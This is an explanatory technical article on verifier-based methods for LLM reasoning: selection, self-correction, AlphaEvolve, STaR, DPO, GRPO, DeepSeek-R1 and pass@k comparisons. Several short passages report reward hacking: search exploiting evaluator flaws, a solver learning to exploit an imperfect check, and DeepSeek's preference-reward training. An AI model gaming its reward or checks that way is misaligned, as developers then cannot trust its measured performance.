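The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks. If the grader misses a fatal error 30 per cent of the time and its checks are independent, a proof with that error passes all five only 0.2 per cent of the time. The rule also rejects some correct proofs, since one that passes each check 90 per cent of the time passes all five only 59 per cent of the time.

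The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In a separate evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on new competitions, the same models scored 21 to 38 per cent by choosing the best of 32 proofs. The comparison doesn't control for compute, and Huang and Yang don't state how many runs each solution took, so the method may deserve less credit than the scores suggest.

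MathArena's test of the published code on a university competition is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5 per cent with the pipeline and 57.7 per cent without it. This test also didn't give both runs equal compute, but Huang and Yang didn't run it, and the competition took place after they had released the code.

### What repeated checks can't correct

The 0.2 per cent figure above assumes independent checks, but a model may misunderstand a proof in the same way every time. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much this matters when a model ranks its own answers. For a pair with one right and one wrong answer, let $p$ be the chance that the model ranks the wrong one at least as high. Then

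$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term measures systematic error (squared bias) and the second measures inconsistency between runs (variance). Suppose single scores misrank one pair 30 per cent of the time and another pair 70 per cent of the time. Averaging many scores will usually rank the first pair correctly but will misrank the second almost every time.

The team gave Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B pools of 128 of their own answers to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. More checking made the rankings more consistent, while the systematic error fell at first and then levelled off. The team estimates that systematic error would account for 91 to 99 per cent of the remaining error as compute grows.

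The paper's own method, SCORPIO, shuffles the answers into groups of four, scores each group together and repeats with new groups. On mathematics and puzzles, it beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points and could match it at 17 to 41 per cent lower cost. Its choices were still, on average, 14.3 points less accurate than a perfect choice from the pool. These results come from small models. Stronger models may have less systematic error, but selection still has a large gap to close between their pass@1 and their coverage. With five attempts on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer set of command-line tasks, that gap is 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Fable 5.1.

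### When checking is easier than solving

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without outside feedback. Revision helped most on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 92.7 per cent, and revision removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on average. It changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1 per cent of the problems.

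On two sets of harder reasoning questions, revision changed right answers to wrong ones on up to 13.25 per cent of the questions. Most models improved on multiple-choice questions from one set, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent. Across that set's sub-tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where other models judged the answers easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with spending the extra calls on new samples, so their results don't show whether revision is the better use of compute.

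An answer that is easy to check may be only part of what the problem asks for. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that common checks such as substitution can confirm a proposed answer but can't prove that there are no others. It would therefore rate substitution as an incomplete check for an equation like $x^2=9$, where substituting 3 confirms one solution but doesn't reveal −3.

For example, the one olympiad problem that Huang and Yang's pipeline failed to solve was to find the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid in a certain way. Gemini found an arrangement with 4,048 tiles, which is easy to check, and then gave a faulty proof that no arrangement could use fewer. The minimum is 2,112.

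When a program can check an answer exactly, as with a SAT problem, developers should use it instead of the model's opinion. A model's self-check is more useful when the model can go through the requirements one by one but a program to check them would be difficult to write. If checking means solving the problem again, a vote among new samples is a safer default. Developers can also train a model to check its own work instead of relying on prompting alone.

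### Evolving a pool of programs

A revision loop follows one answer at a time and can get stuck on a poor approach. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of answers and uses the best of them as material for new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, does this for programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and provides an evaluator, a script that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

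1. Choose a parent program from the pool, along with a few other high-scoring or unusual programs.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt.
3. Ask a language model for an edit to the parent.
4. Run the edited program, score it and add it to the pool if it is good enough.

Suppose the programs pack boxes into lorries, and the best two in the pool fill 84 and 83 per cent of the space by different methods. If a prompt includes both, the model could combine them into a program that fills 86 per cent, which then becomes a parent. If the pool kept only minor variants of the best program, the second method would be lost. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps some variety in the pool. It also runs quick tests first so that bad programs waste little compute.

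The original system used Gemini models with frozen weights, so only the pool improved. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. Google also used it to improve job scheduling in its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

Evolutionary search suits problems where programs get graded scores, because small gains show which edits to build on. It works poorly for a question with one right answer and a pass-or-fail check, since every failed attempt scores the same. It also depends heavily on the evaluator, because a search over thousands of edits may exploit any flaw in it.

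### Lessons that carry over to new problems

AlphaEvolve's pool serves one problem. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, instead collects advice for later problems. Its name refers to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and adjusts the solver's weights accordingly. Training-Free GRPO makes the same comparison but writes the result down as text:

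1. The solver answers each practice problem five times, with the current lessons in its prompt.
2. A script marks the answers against the known ones.
3. If a problem has both right and wrong answers, the model summarizes each attempt and writes a short lesson about why some succeeded.
4. The model uses the new lessons to add to, delete from or modify the library, or leaves it unchanged.

For example, if the model misplaced a point in every wrong attempt at a geometry problem, the lesson might be to check the stated order of the points before calculating.

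The team went through 100 mathematics problems three times with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters that could also run code. This took six hours and cost about $18. The team compares it with ReTool, a reinforcement learning method that cost about $10,000 to train a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Solver and method | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
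| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, stored lessons | $18 | 80.0% → 82.7% | 67.9% → 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, stored lessons | $4 | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% |

DeepSeek's final scores were higher than the trained model's, but so were its starting scores. The two 32-billion-parameter models are a fairer comparison because they started with similar scores. Reinforcement learning raised one model's scores by about 37 and 26 points, while stored lessons raised the other's by about 4 and 6. Stored lessons can therefore improve a strong model slightly using few resources, but they don't replace training a weaker one.

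The practice mattered. DeepSeek's scores fell slightly, to 79.8 and 67.3 per cent, when it wrote the same number of lessons without attempting the problems. When it practised without the known answers, it scored 80.7 and 68.9 per cent, so most of the gain depended on checking its attempts against them.

Learning the lessons costs less than training a model, but using them costs more. The team estimates a cost per problem of about $0.02 for DeepSeek with its lessons and $0.005 for the trained model on fully occupied hardware. At those prices, the higher cost of use would cancel the saving of nearly $10,000 after about 665,000 problems.

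Every lesson takes up space in every prompt. Fifty lessons of 40 tokens each add 2,000 tokens, but 5,000 would add 200,000, which is more than many models can accept. Long before that, the solver may overlook the lesson it needs or follow one that doesn't apply. The experiments used only 100 practice problems, so they provide little evidence about much larger libraries. A system can limit the length by retrieving only the relevant lessons, as Agent KB does, but it then needs a reliable way to find them.

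Changing tasks is easier with stored lessons than with changed weights. After training in mathematics, ReTool's model scored 18.3 per cent on a web-search test, compared with 31.9 per cent for the untrained model. DeepSeek improved from 63.2 to 67.8 per cent on the same test when given a separate library of lessons from 100 web-search tasks. This shows the benefit of swapping libraries, but not that lessons from one subject help in another.

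Stored lessons are also readable, so a person can find and delete a bad one. This helps when the check is imperfect, because a solver can learn from its context how to exploit the check as well as how to solve the problem.

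## Training the solver on checked answers

Selection, search and revision all require extra work on every new problem, such as generating more samples, processing longer prompts or running checks. With training, most of this work happens in advance, on practice problems with checkable answers.

### Keeping the answers that pass

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest way to train on checked answers:

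1. Sample several answers to each practice problem.
2. Check them against known answers or with a test suite.
3. Keep those that pass and remove duplicates.
4. Fine-tune the solver to imitate them, which means raising the probability of each of their tokens.
5. Sample again with the new solver, and repeat until accuracy on held-out problems stops improving.

Easy problems can dominate the training set. With 32 samples per problem, a problem that the solver gets right 90 per cent of the time yields about 29 correct answers, while one that it gets right 5 per cent of the time yields one or two on average, and about a fifth of such problems yield none. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem reduces the imbalance.

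In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and took one answer per problem by greedy decoding. When the answer was wrong, they gave the model the correct one as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the model succeeded, they added the reasoning to the training set but left out the hint.

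| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J nearly matched the 73.0 per cent scored by a GPT-3 model thirty times larger that had learned only from final answers. Hints helped there because they added reasoning for another 8.5 per cent of the training questions, compared with only 0.5 per cent on GSM8K. The loop also requires a solver with some initial ability, and it failed with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition.

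Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied the loop to Google's larger PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 problems from MATH and 2,342 programming problems from a set called APPS. Their version, ReST-EM, samples many answers per problem and maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to problem $x$ under the weights $\theta$. The reward $r$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, so failed answers have no effect on the weights. The trained models did better than models fine-tuned on human-written solutions, and both pass@k and majority voting improved. After a couple of rounds the gains became small, perhaps because the models were overfitting to so few problems.

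Both teams were concerned about solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, but they traced them to different causes. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 produced more of these solutions and led to worse models. Singh and colleagues sampled at a nonzero temperature without reporting this problem, but in preliminary experiments they found that hints produced many more such solutions. The difference may come from the models, since a weak solver gets more of its right answers by luck. Reading a few dozen of the kept solutions is a simple way to estimate how many have wrong reasoning.

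The two methods also restart training from the original model in every round and use the latest solver only to generate data. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing to train the previous round's model. Accuracy on the training task was similar, but the restarted models did much better on other tasks.

Imitating only successes can also make a model's confidence less reliable. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as prioritizing accuracy and often worsening calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Poor calibration would matter to a developer who uses the solver's confidence to decide when to stop sampling.

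### Using the failures as well

Incorrect answers can be used to train a verifier. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which improves a solver and a verifier together, using incorrect solutions that STaR would discard. V-STaR raised accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent on mathematics and programming tests with LLaMA 2 models. The verifier still has to choose among sampled answers at inference.

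Preference training uses failures to change the solver itself. The developer pairs a right answer $y^+$ with a wrong answer $y^-$ to the same problem and trains the solver to favour the right one. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

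where $\pi_\theta$ is the solver in training, $\pi_0$ is the base model, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the solver should move from the base model. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta=0.25$ and training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.53.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it also falls to 0.53 if the right answer becomes half as probable and the wrong one an eighth as probable. Developers should therefore track the probability of the right answers as well as the loss. Problems that the solver always or never gets right supply no pairs. Pairs from an old version of the solver may contain mistakes that the current version no longer makes.

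### One GRPO update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also learns from failures, but it collects new answers as the solver changes. Its usual objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

With a pass-or-fail check, the first term is the solver's success rate. The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, using the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the solver's own answers.

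Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this. Suppose the solver writes eight answers to one problem and two pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

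The normalized reward is $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ for each passing answer and $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$ for each failing one. The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing answers and lowers it for every token in the six failures, so a sound first step in a failed answer loses probability along with the later mistake. Over many samples, though, a sound step should appear more often in passing answers and gain probability overall.

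Developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers to save sampling time, so the solver drifts from the version that wrote them. GRPO limits how far any one answer can push it. Let $\rho_i$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the solver wrote it. For each answer, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

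averaged over the group, minus the KL penalty. The clip function holds $\rho_i$ within the stated range. If $\varepsilon=0.2$, a passing answer stops affecting the weights once it has become 20 per cent more probable, and a failing one stops once it has become 20 per cent less probable. Many implementations apply this limit to each token separately.

The older algorithm PPO compares each answer with the prediction of a second model, usually about as large as the solver. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less memory and tuning.

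### Matching the problems to the solver

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update except the KL penalty. The same happens if all eight pass. A solver can learn from a problem only when its group contains both right and wrong answers, and with $G$ samples at a success rate of $p$ the chance of this is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$:

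| Solver's success rate | Mixed groups, 8 samples | Mixed groups, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |

At a success rate of 1 per cent, the solver has to write about 13 groups of eight answers to produce one group that it can learn from. A developer can avoid much of this waste by sampling 8 or 16 answers to each practice problem in advance and starting with the problems that get both right and wrong answers. The developer has to repeat this during training, because as the solver improves, some problems become too easy and some that were too hard become useful. Larger groups or partial credit can help with the hardest problems.

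The standard deviation in the formula also affects how much weight each problem gets. With large groups, GRPO in effect divides a problem's contribution by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is its success rate. A problem with a success rate of 5 per cent then gets about 2.3 times as much weight as one with 50 per cent, if its groups contain any right answers.

### The common target of selection and training

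In the ideal case, training and selection aim at the same distribution of answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, state the formula, which they credit to Korbak and colleagues (2022). The solver that maximizes the RLVR objective gives each answer its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalized so that the probabilities add up to 1:

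$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

To see why, rearrange the formula as $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$ and substitute it into the objective for any solver $\pi$:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every solver. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at $\pi=\pi^*$.

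With a pass-or-fail reward, every right answer gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every wrong answer gets a factor of 1. A base success rate of $p$ therefore becomes

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

If $p=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$, the factor is $e^4\approx54.6$ and the success rate becomes $10.9/(10.9+0.8)$, or 93 per cent. With the same $\beta$, the success rate becomes 36 per cent if $p=0.01$ and stays at 0 if $p=0$, because zero times any factor is zero.

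A developer could produce the same distribution without training by sampling answers from the base model until one is accepted, accepting every answer that passes and each failing answer with probability $e^{-4}$, about 2 per cent. This takes 4.7 samples per problem on average at $p=0.2$, whereas the ideally trained solver needs one. Best-of-12 with an exact verifier also succeeds 93 per cent of the time. All three methods preserve the relative frequencies of the right answers, so a solution three times as common as another in the base model remains so.

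As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target contains only right answers, in their original proportions, and ReST-EM trains the solver to imitate this distribution. DPO comes from the same formula. Subtracting the wrong answer's reward from the right answer's cancels $Z$ and leaves $\beta$ times the bracketed difference in the DPO loss.

### Why real training departs from the ideal

The derivation treats each problem separately, as if training could set its probabilities freely. A real solver uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can raise or lower its success on another. This means that its success rate on a problem can rise even if it starts at practically zero. In STaR's addition experiment, GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers at first. When trained without hints, it generally did badly on n-digit sums until it could do (n−1)-digit sums well. The next section covers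 a separate dispute over whether RLVR teaches abilities that the base model lacked or mostly makes its existing ones more reliable.

The solver also learns only from answers it samples during training. If right answers have a probability of one in a million, the formula still multiplies that probability, but a training run may never sample a right answer. Training can also change the relative probabilities of right answers. Talwar and colleagues cite a study that found GRPO shifts extra probability towards the answers the base model already ranked highly.

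The base model in the formula may not stay fixed either. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest solver every 400 steps. If each stage reached its target exactly, $k$ stages would multiply a right answer's base probability by $e^{k/\beta}$ before normalization, so the pull towards the original model would weaken each time. That pull was already weak because DeepSeek used $\beta=0.001$. This makes $e^{1/\beta}$ so large that the ideal solver would almost always succeed on any problem the base model could realistically solve at all. The limit on such a run is therefore how well the solver learns from its samples and applies what it learned to new problems.

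Even when a solver reaches the target distribution, its accuracy also depends on the reward. Talwar and colleagues trained models to favour answers to which the base model already assigned high probability, without checking whether they were correct. The models came much closer to the target distribution than earlier sampling methods had, but accuracy gains were inconsistent and depended on the model and the task.

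### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A script rewarded correct final answers and passing programs, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The answer length limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after it, and both accuracy and length jumped at the change.

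On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's single-try accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. A majority vote raised the final figure to 86.7 per cent, so repeated sampling still helped after training. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The trained model also used much more computation per attempt than the base model. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent. The gain in pass@1 therefore comes from both better reasoning per token and more tokens. Some AIME problems may also have appeared in the base model's training text, although DeepSeek removed exact overlaps and took its mathematical training problems only from competitions before 2023.

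R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The released model, R1, went through four stages to correct this. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give scores after each one:

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
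| Stage 1: fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Stage 3: fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| Stage 4: reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

Stage 3 is largely rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DeepSeek sampled answers from the stage 2 model, kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable, and added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this as further training of the stage 2 model, but DeepSeek reports restarting from the base model, as STaR and ReST-EM do. If so, a base model reached 78.1 per cent on AIME by imitating answers generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

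The final stage added trained scorers for helpfulness and safety, which scripts cannot check. DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek's published cost covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Part of the work | Processor hours | Cost |
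|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

For R1-Zero, this is about 4 cents per sampled answer. The total excludes the cost of training the base model and of preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, so a team starting from scratch would pay far more.

### A small run with three rewards

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, give a recipe that a small team could afford. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions came from MuSiQue, where each answer depends on two to four linked facts. Each step worked as follows:

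1. The solver makes five attempts at each question. In each attempt it can search repeatedly, and every search adds five passages to its context.
2. An attempt ends when the solver answers, after ten turns, or at 8,192 tokens.
3. A script compares the answer with the reference answers and assigns a reward.
4. GRPO updates the weights with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\beta=0.001$. It skips the tokens of the retrieved passages, because the solver didn't write them.

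One pass through the data took about 312 steps and cost $120 to $140 on four rented processors. The team tested the models on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training. Exact-match accuracy rose from 9.2 per cent before training to 35.2 per cent in the best run. Before any training, replacing a long default prompt with a short one had already multiplied the model's accuracy by 6.6, and choosing among twelve further versions had multiplied it by about 1.7 again.

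The team compared three reward designs, with three runs of each. The first gave credit only for an exact match. The second used token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. For example, if the reference is "New York City", the answer "New York" scores 0.8 because it contains no wrong words but only two of the three right ones. The third added a minimum reward of 0.1 for an attempt in the correct format.

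| Reward | "New York" for "New York City" | Wrong answer in the right format | Mean accuracy by step 180 | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 27.1% | 24.9–30.1% |
| Token F1 | 0.8 | 0 | 30.5% | 28.3–31.8% |
| Token F1 with a minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 30.7% | 29.2–32.2% |

Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in all three sets of runs, even though the test also used exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that too many groups of attempts had identical rewards. This is plausible because fewer than 5 per cent of attempts early in training were exact matches, and at that rate at most about a fifth of groups of five would contain both a success and a failure. Partial credit can distinguish between answers that an exact-match check would score as zero. But the team did not record how much rewards varied within groups, and it acknowledges that larger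 groups might also have solved the problem. With 16 attempts per group, up to about half the groups would have contained both a success and a failure.

On questions that need several facts, the exact-match models also failed to finish and gave no answer in 22.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 12.7 per cent for token F1 and 5.0 per cent for the version with a minimum. All three designs did best with two searches, and when the exact-match models finished after two, they were slightly more accurate than the others. Exact match gives an unfinished attempt and a wrong answer the same score of zero, so training does less to encourage finishing.

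The ranking is still uncertain. If the rewards made no difference, the chance that any one of the three designs would come last all three times is 11 per cent, and the chance for a design named in advance is 1/27, or about 4 per cent. One exact-match run that continued to 310 steps rose from 24.9 to 31.8 per cent, so this reward may just start slowly. The team also chose the best checkpoint of each run on the same questions that it used to report accuracy. In an earlier study with models of 3 billion parameters and more, plain token F1 did worse than exact match because the models stopped giving answers.

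Values of the three training rewards can't be compared directly, because the version with a minimum gives credit for well-formed wrong answers. In one set of runs, that version had the highest peak reward but the lowest peak rate of exact matches. A developer choosing between the rewards needs a separate test that uses the same measure for all three.

### Verification against copying

A developer could skip the verifier and train the solver to imitate good solutions from people, search or a stronger model. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, this uses data and compute less efficiently than training or search with a verifier. They define a verifier-based method as one that learns from rewards for the base model's own attempts, while a verifier-free method only imitates an expert's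 solutions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning counts as verifier-free, even though a check selected the solutions, because the solver imitates them all without learning which were better.

The theorem uses a reward that favours quick solutions. A solver has a budget of $H$ tokens and earns roughly one point for each token left when it reaches a right answer. With a budget of 1,000, finding the answer after 200 tokens earns about 800 points and finding it after 900 earns about 100. Given $n$ training examples, copying falls short of the best expert by order $H/\sqrt n$ in the worst case, whereas a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most order $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the first shortfall grows as $\sqrt H$ and the second stays constant. Ignoring constant factors, raising both $H$ and $n$ from 1,024 to 4,096 increases the first shortfall from 32 to 64 points and leaves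 the second at 1.

The result depends on three conditions:

- The base model's solutions to a problem must vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer, a property that the paper calls heterogeneity. Copying such a mixture is hard.
- The base model must have a reasonable chance of scoring well above its own average on each problem (anti-concentration). Otherwise the verifier has nothing better to find.
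- The expert's solutions must not be too different from what the base model could produce.

Setlur and colleagues checked the second condition on MATH with a Llama model. About a quarter of the model's correct solutions met the required threshold on both easy and hard problems.

They tested reinforcement learning itself only on an artificial task, in which GPT2-xl, a small, older model, had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. Reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert up to fairly large token budgets, while imitation fell further behind as the budget grew. Imitation performed better than reinforcement learning when the base model's solutions varied little.

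The experiments on real mathematics compared imitation with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning with long answers needed too much compute. The imitating models, built on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, learned from sequences of wrong attempts followed by a right one. Best-of-N, using a scorer trained on the base model's answers, matched them on MATH with about an eighth of the tokens per problem, or with less than a sixth of the training data. The result again depended on heterogeneity, with imitation 2.1 points more accurate on the problems with the least varied solutions and best-of-N 4.7 points more accurate on those with the most varied. Best-of-N also outperformed s1, a model trained to copy the reasoning of one of Google's Gemini models, with the same token budget.

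These experiments support using a verifier, but they provide little direct evidence that reinforcement learning beats imitation on realistic problems. The theorem also has little bearing on copying a much stronger model, because it assumes an expert close to the base model. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage and reports that they outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Copying a stronger model may be the better way to start training a small solver that rarely succeeds on its own, because RLVR can't learn from groups in which every answer fails.

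## Testing what training added beyond more sampling

Training can raise pass@1 in two ways. The solver may learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may become more reliable on problems it could already solve within a few hundred attempts. Both help a user who sees only one answer, but a developer with an exact check could get the second gain without training by sampling the base model more. The distinction also affects how much more training can help, since a solver that only becomes more reliable will eventually run out of problems to improve on.

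### Comparing coverage at many values of k

The usual test is to draw hundreds of samples per problem from both the base model and the trained model, then compare their pass@k from $k=1$ upwards. If the trained model stays ahead at large k, it is probably solving problems that the base model can't. If the base model catches up, training mostly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

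Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance on each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 50 per cent on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 79.7% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained solver solves eight times as many problems as the base model, but the base model solves more with 32 attempts because it still has some chance of solving every problem.

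A crossing like this doesn't prove that the trained solver can no longer solve the 20 problems. If its chance of solving each one on a given attempt were 0.1 per cent instead of zero, 128 attempts would solve only about 12 per cent of them, and the base model would still be far ahead. If a solver fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pass@k therefore compares what two solvers achieve within a given number of attempts, and doesn't show what they could solve with more.

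Lucky guesses also inflate coverage at large k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a solver that guessed at random would get 23 per cent of problems right at least once with 256 attempts at each, and 64 per cent with 1,024. On hard problems, one or two right answers among hundreds decide the result, so someone has to read the reasoning behind them. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for programs, which rarely pass a whole test suite by chance.

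Finally, equal numbers of attempts may not use the same number of tokens. If the trained solver in the example wrote answers twice as long, 16 of its attempts would use as many tokens as 32 from the base model. At equal token counts, the base model would then catch up when the trained solver had made 16 attempts instead of 32. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons below match attempts, not tokens.

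### The case that training concentrates existing ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on publicly released solvers. For mathematics, they compared pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) each with a version further trained with RLVR. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, giving both solvers the same prompt with no worked examples.

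The trained solvers led at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. The results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images, but the starting models in those experiments had already been trained beyond pretraining. One of the coding models, for example, started from a solver distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it had been trained to imitate R1's answers.

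The team checked by hand whether correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K problems with a success rate below 5 per cent, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning. On the hardest of the remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but the checks found no evidence that the base models' lead came from lucky guesses.

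The trained solvers also solved few new problems. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained solver solved 20, and the starting model had already solved 19 of them.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Their GRPO run shows how the effect develops:

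| Training steps | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

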